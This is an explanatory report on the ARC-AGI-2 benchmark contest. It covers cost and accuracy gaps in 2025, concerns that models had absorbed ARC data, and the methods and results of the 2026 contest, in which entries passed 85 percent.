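In December 2025, ARC Prize wrote that the accuracy gap to the grand prize was "now primarily bottlenecked by engineering", while closing the efficiency gap still required science and new ideas. The best verified results of the time show the difference:

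| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC's Kaggle entry | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement | 54% | about $30 |

NVARC's score comes from the private set and the others from the semi-private set, but the organizers had matched the two in difficulty.

Poetiq, an AI company, built a refinement loop around Google's commercial model Gemini 3 Pro, in which the model repeatedly generates a solution, checks it and revises it. The loop added 23 points without any change to the model, but multiplied the cost by nearly 40. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's commercial model, at about $60 per task.

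If cost is ignored, the accuracy gap is between 54% and 85%. ARC Prize argued that AI could already automate a task reliably if the model knew enough about the subject and a program could check its answers. ARC puzzles allow such a check, because a program can test whether a proposed rule reproduces the demonstration pairs. Better models and refinement loops should therefore raise scores without a scientific breakthrough.

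The efficiency gap is the difference between that kind of spending and the Kaggle limits. At $30 per task, Poetiq's system would cost about $7,200 for the contest's 240 puzzles, while an entry gets $50 of computing. The system would have to become nearly 150 times cheaper to fit the budget, and its score of 54% would still be 31 points short of 85%. ARC Prize thought closing the gap required new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge, because the models reasoned well only about subjects covered by their training.

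The two gaps are harder to separate than the forecast implies. ARC Prize expected engineering to lower the cost of automation in general, and a team can also do compute-heavy work outside the contest run, as NVARC did with its synthetic puzzles. The forecast included no date for reaching 85% and no estimate of how likely a win in 2026 was. ARC Prize promised to run the ARC-AGI-2 contest again in 2026.

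### Had the models absorbed ARC data?

While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that its reasoning contained the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The model had received grids of digits, with no mention of ARC or colors, but 3 is green and 6 is magenta in ARC's color code. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in what the model had learned.

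This is good evidence that the model had encountered ARC material, but not that it had seen hidden puzzles, since the public ones use the same code. ARC Prize was concerned that if hidden puzzles closely resemble public ones, a model trained on large amounts of public ARC data can do well on the hidden set without having memorized any of its answers. ARC Prize believed this was happening with both versions of the benchmark, but could not tell whether developers had done it deliberately or how much it raised scores.

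A private set therefore protects against memorized answers but not against extensive practice on similar puzzles. Any later high score, including one above 85%, would show that a system can solve new puzzles of this type, but it would be weaker evidence that the system can handle unfamiliar problems in general, which the benchmark was meant to measure. The same caution applies to Kaggle entries. Within the contest rules, their developers openly train on public puzzles and synthetic tasks and may start from open-weight models already trained on ARC data.

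ARC Prize responded by changing the format. It planned to release ARC-AGI-3 in early 2026, with hundreds of new interactive games in which a system must explore, plan and work out the goal for itself.

### What competitors expected

On the day the contest closed, with the best live scores around 27%, Barbadillo wrote that there was "still a long way to go" to reach 85%. Barbadillo expected the first solution to come from a system that writes programs and trains on its failed attempts while working on a puzzle. Code can be checked, and it can express any combination of rules. Models that draw grids directly might also succeed with more training data, a better-suited architecture and improved test-time training, but Barbadillo thought that would be harder.

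Barbadillo acknowledged that the results did not yet support this prediction, and called for a stronger program-writing model, a search that revises earlier attempts, and better use of failures. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful programs, had raised the share of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles solved from 22.3% to 27%, but after longer training the model produced gibberish. Barbadillo also guessed that, at least on a limited budget, a model of any size would fail on puzzles far from its training data if it stayed fixed during the test. Poetiq's approach relied on a fixed model, though with a far larger budget.

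Trelis had started with a similar belief in programs but turned to diffusion models and the Tiny Recursive Model, which it considered more promising. It suggested that programs might work if people waited for stronger models that could write correct examples for the hardest puzzles, though it would have found that unsatisfying. It preferred a system that could build up from simple programs to difficult ones by itself, but did not know whether this was possible. It also considered the best model size an open question, since existing approaches ranged from 100 million to more than 10 billion parameters.

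The ARChitects wanted a single model trained on its own unfinished grids, and they also saw other ways to improve their entry. According to Lambda's published account, they had found a signal they could use to stop work on easy puzzles early and leave more time for hard ones, but had no time to tune it. Another version of their revision method, which added random noise, solved different puzzles but needed more rounds than the contest budget allowed.

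The ARChitects' account gives no date or odds for reaching 85%. Neither does NVIDIA's announcement of NVARC's win or ARC Prize's summary of its interview with MindsAI.

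## How entries passed 85 percent in 2026

ARC Prize ran its last contest on ARC-AGI-2 from March 25 to November 2, 2026. Entrants described in detail in their papers how scores on the semi-private set rose to 56.67%. The winner scored 91.25% on the private set, but the first press reports do not explain how.

### Rules and prizes

In March, ARC Prize guaranteed $500,000 for the five best scores, however low, because this was the benchmark's final year in the contest. It offered another $200,000 for reaching 85% on the private set. ARC Prize later divided the same $700,000 differently:

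| Award | March rules | Later rules |
|---|---|---|
| Top scores | $500,000 for five places, $425,000 of it for first | $275,000 for eight places, $75,000 of it for first |
| Best write-up of a solution | none | $275,000 |
| At least 85% on the private set | $200,000 | $150,000 |

In the later rules, the "grand prize" is the write-up award, which judges decide using six equally weighted criteria. The award for reaching 85% is a "bonus prize" in both versions.

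Faisal reports that the four teams above 85% shared a bonus of $150,000. The amount matches the later rules, so the $200,000 in the March version was out of date. Both versions of the rules say the bonus goes to the "first eligible solution". Neither mentions sharing, though ARC Prize had provided for it in 2025. Faisal does not explain why the foundation divided the money.

Both versions of the rules leave the hardware limits to a later announcement, but entrants describe the same limits as in 2025. *ARCANA* (2026) and *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) both report a limit of four L4 chips and twelve hours, with no internet access. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) also reports a twelve-hour limit and describes software prepared for L4 chips.

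There were still 240 hidden puzzles, half semi-private and half private. Nguyen and Trinh ran NVARC's released program three times on the semi-private puzzles, and it averaged 29.12%. It had scored 27.64% in 2025, so the puzzles were either the same or about equally hard. The scoring had not changed either. Each puzzle has one, two or three test inputs, so its score is a multiple of 1/6, and if all 120 semi-private puzzles carry equal weight, their average is a multiple of 1/720. All 89 different scores that Nguyen and Trinh received were multiples of 1/720.

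### Adding a search without neural networks

The search program that Case and Danger added to NVARC's entry, AlexNot, looks for short programs that explain a puzzle's demonstration pairs. Like CompressARC, it treats the shortest description as the best explanation, but it searches explicit programs instead of training a network. The search is evolutionary, meaning it repeatedly alters candidate programs and keeps the better ones.

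AlexNot alone scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set and cost $0.000035 per puzzle. It runs on all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes on the contest machine, which leaves nearly all of the twelve hours for NVARC's program.

The combination scored 31.53% in the live standings, 2.4 points above the average of NVARC's program in Nguyen and Trinh's runs. This difference could be due to chance. Nguyen and Trinh ran nine versions of the NVARC system two to five times each, unchanged, and the scores of a single version had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. The puzzles stay the same between runs, so this variation comes from the program. If two versions are each run only once, their scores must differ by about 5.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

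*Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* describes another way to divide the time. A language model writes programs for at most 60% of the twelve hours, and an evolutionary search then tries to improve them.

### How many tokens fit into twelve hours

Nguyen and Trinh, of a university in Hanoi, tested three open-weight models in 189 runs on the semi-private set. Two were reasoning models, which write tens of thousands of tokens before answering. NVARC had judged such models too slow for the 2025 contest.

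One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, has 27 billion parameters and produces about 490 tokens per second on the contest machine when it works on many puzzles in parallel:

490 tokens per second × 43,200 seconds ≈ 21 million tokens

The 120 public evaluation puzzles have 172 test inputs, or 1.43 each. At the same rate, the 240 hidden puzzles have about 340:

21 million tokens ÷ 340 test inputs ≈ 62,000 tokens per test input

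The model used an average of about 52,000 tokens per attempt, out of a limit of 64,000. There was time for only one long attempt at each test input.

### More training for NVARC's model

Nguyen and Trinh's third model was NVARC's own, which has 4 billion parameters and outputs grids directly. They trained it further on 1,920 real puzzles from both versions of the benchmark, including the public evaluation set with its answers. Only 1,147 of these puzzles were distinct, because many appear in both versions. The training took ten hours on one L4 chip before the contest run and raised the average score from 28.96% (four runs) to 31.72% (22 runs).

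They then changed how the program divides its time among puzzles. NVARC's version allows 20 minutes per puzzle, while theirs starts with the puzzles that should take the least work and recalculates the limit from the time remaining, up to 50 minutes. With some smaller changes, this version averaged 33.06% over five runs, with a best run of 34.86%. The gain from training is too large and too well tested to be chance, but the last 1.3 points might be chance.

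Synthetic tasks did not help. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 of them from 12,000 rules, each of which had to behave differently from the others on a fixed set of grids. Each synthetic puzzle had to rule out the most similar competing rules, and it was kept only if none of 12 shortcuts, such as copying the output of a demonstration, could solve it. A model trained on the real puzzles and all the synthetic ones scored 28.61%, no better than NVARC's original model, and no other mixture with synthetic tasks beat training on the real puzzles alone.

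One possible reason is that the synthetic puzzles did not resemble real ones closely enough. The output was smaller than the input in 84% of the synthetic puzzles' grid pairs, compared with 23% in the public evaluation set. About 90% of the puzzles in NVARC's original training were already synthetic, so Nguyen and Trinh tested only whether adding more would help, not whether NVARC's synthetic puzzles were useful in 2025.

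### A reasoning model with 27 billion parameters

Qwen3.8-27B at first scored 26.81% within the contest limits, less than NVARC's much smaller model. ARC Prize had measured 42.36% for it on the same puzzles without the time limit, at $0.45 per puzzle. Nguyen and Trinh reached that level within the twelve hours:

| Change | Semi-private score |
|---|---|
| Original model, two attempts of up to 64,000 tokens | 26.81% |
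| Further training, attempts of up to 32,000 tokens | 28.19% |
| Token limit built into the software that runs the model, faster generation | 33.61% |
| A Python program after each answer | 37.22% |
| More compact number format, attempts at repair | 36.25% |
| First attempt of up to 48,000 tokens | 37.08% |
| First attempt of up to 56,000 tokens, started for every input before any second attempt | 44.03% |

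The main difficulty was deciding when to stop the model. When an attempt reaches the token limit, the program ends the reasoning and makes the model answer. In one test on public puzzles, only 14 of 168 such answers were right. When the model finished on its own, 42% to 86% of its answers were right, depending on the length of the reasoning, though part of this difference is because hard puzzles take longer. Raising the limit avoids cutting the model off but uses up the available time. With two attempts of up to 88,000 tokens, the score fell to 18.89% because many test inputs received no answer.

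Building the limit into the software saved time. Previously, the program sent a second request for each answer, and the model had to process its reasoning again before replying. In a separate test, the new version completed 38% more attempts per hour.

The Python programs served as a check. After drawing its answer, the model wrote the rule as a program, and a computer ran it on the demonstration pairs. If the program reproduced all of them, its output for the test input ranked ahead of the drawn grid. In the public tests, between 73% and 78% of such programs also got the test input right. In 2025, Trelis and Barbadillo had found too few working programs for this kind of check to help much.

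The new schedule produced the largest single gain, 7 points. Together, the changes made after the further training added nearly 16 points. If this model's scores vary as much as NVARC's, only the new schedule's gain and the 5.4 points from the third row are large enough, among those changes, to distinguish from chance.

The further training had no measurable effect. Nguyen and Trinh had the model solve public puzzles, kept 1,036 pieces of reasoning that led to correct answers, and trained the model on them. With one attempt of up to 64,000 tokens, the trained model solved 63 of the 172 public evaluation inputs, compared with 57 to 64 in different runs of the original. With everything else unchanged, a later training set that included reasoning from other models lowered the contest score from 44.03% to 29.03%. Nguyen and Trinh did not test why.

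### Fitting a model with 125 billion parameters onto four chips

Their best result came from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 48 layers contains 512 small networks, called experts, and uses 10 of them for each token, plus one that all tokens share. Only about 6 billion of the model's 125 billion parameters are active for each token, which keeps computation low, but all the experts have to fit in memory.

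On the contest machine, the model's parameters left about 2.2 of the 22 gigabytes on each chip for everything else. That space had to hold intermediate results for every token of an attempt until the attempt ended, so the machine could run only 13 to 19 attempts in parallel. It generated 342 tokens per second. In a simulation with first attempts of up to 96,000 tokens, the model left 160 of about 343 test inputs unanswered.

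Nguyen and Trinh made room by removing experts. They started from published lists that score each expert j by its average contribution:

S_j = (1/|X_j|) × the sum, over all tokens x in X_j, of g_j(x)·‖f_j(x)‖

X_j is the set of tokens for which the model uses expert j, ‖f_j(x)‖ is the size of the expert's output, and g_j(x) is the weight the model gives that output. Removing an expert with a low score should have little effect on the model's results. After the cut to 384 experts per layer, the model solved public puzzles in 87 of 246 attempts, compared with 78 before, so the cut did no measurable harm.

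Cutting further was harder. The model solved only 66 attempts with the published list of 288 experts, and only 58 with the 288 experts it used most often on ARC puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh then modified the published list, replacing up to 16 experts per layer that the model hardly used on ARC puzzles. That version solved 80, but errors kept many of its Python programs from running. Adding eight experts per layer, chosen mainly for their role in writing code, reduced the share of programs with such errors from 38% to 5.5%.

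| Experts per layer | Main changes | Semi-private score |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | long attempts, faster software | 25.00% |
| 384 | fewer experts | 32.64% |
| 288 | fewer experts, time-out fault fixed | 44.17% |
| 296 | experts for code, new prompt and schedule | 53.33% |
| 296 | model can test its program before answering | 54.44% and 55.28% in two runs |
| 296 | lower token limit for puzzles with one test input | 56.67% |

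The scores of 25.00% and 32.64% understate how well those versions performed, because a fault restarted every attempt that took more than two hours. Most of the other steps made several changes at once, so the table does not show how much each change contributed. Removing experts freed enough memory for the machine to run 56 attempts in parallel.

The last two versions used a refinement loop, in which the model could run its program on the demonstration pairs up to twice, check which cells were wrong and revise the program before answering. The best score, 56.67%, is equivalent to solving 68 of the 120 puzzles.

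### The December 4 results

Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, equivalent to 109.5 puzzles. Tufa Labs, MindsAI's partner in 2025, came second. Faisal does not give Tufa Labs' score or name the other two teams above 85%. A program that solves 85% of such puzzles on average would score as high as Chen's only about 2% to 3% of the time, so Chen's program probably did not pass the target through a lucky selection of puzzles.

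EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports the score and that Chen won the first ARC-AGI grand prize. Under the later rules, that prize would be the $275,000 for the best write-up. Faisal puts Chen's total winnings at roughly $450,000, including money from the separate paper contest. ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* lists another $450,000 in awards for that contest.

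Entrants submitted 708 papers in 2026. Faisal compares this with 90 in 2024, but ARC Prize received those 90 papers in 2025.

Neither press report describes Chen's model, its training or how it finds and checks answers, and neither explains the other three teams' methods. Faisal attributes progress in 2026 to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation". That is too general to identify a method, since Case and Danger's entry combined both and scored 31.53%. According to Faisal, all the winning programs are open source and can run offline, so other researchers should be able to examine them.

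### Why scores rose so much

Better open-weight models explain part of the rise. Run without the time limit, Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on the contest machine, scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 had in December 2025 and cost about a fifth as much per puzzle. NVARC's older model never exceeded 34.86% in Nguyen and Trinh's runs, despite far more attempts to improve it.

Better use of the twelve hours was just as necessary, because Qwen3.8-27B initially lost more than a third of its score to the time limit. But scheduling doesn't help when none of a model's attempts is right. Nguyen and Trinh gave their trained version of Qwen3.8-27B between 8 and 22 attempts at each public evaluation input and counted an input as solved if any attempt was right. It scored 59.6%, even though it had trained on some of these puzzles. With perfect scheduling and perfect selection among those attempts, it would still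 have fallen 25 points short of 85%.

New methods also raised scores without a large language model. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. NVARC scored 27.64% in 2025 with about 50 times as many parameters. New methods may also account for the four teams' winning scores. A stronger model, a better method or both could explain the 35-point gap between Nguyen and Trinh's best score and Chen's.

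It is harder to assess whether a model absorbed ARC data in training. A model that had memorized published answers should do much better on public puzzles than on hidden ones. In ARC Prize's tests, Qwen3.8-27B fully solved 40 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles, or 33% without partial credit, and scored 42.36% on the semi-private set. These results are evidence that this model did not memorize the answers.

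Extensive practice on similar puzzles, ARC Prize's concern in 2025, may have helped. Nguyen and Trinh's experiments suggest that additional practice has limited value, since nearly 2,000 real puzzles added less than three points to NVARC's model and almost 96,000 synthetic ones added nothing. But the model had already trained on over 100,000 puzzles. The experiments also do not measure what the Qwen models learned from any ARC material in their original training, and the winners may have used other models.

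According to Faisal's summary, the organizers connect the results to a year in which frontier AI proved able to work exhaustively through open problems once someone had stated them formally. They cite AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of a result about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The strongest commercial models could not take part in the offline Kaggle run, so this does not directly explain the scores, but they could help entrants prepare. Case and Danger used Claude for code and research, and Nguyen and Trinh had an AI agent check the reasoning in their training data.

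No one won the $700,000 grand prize for the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. It requires a score of 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, and the best entry, by Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. In the first quarter of 2027, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether AI can create new ideas instead of applying known ones.
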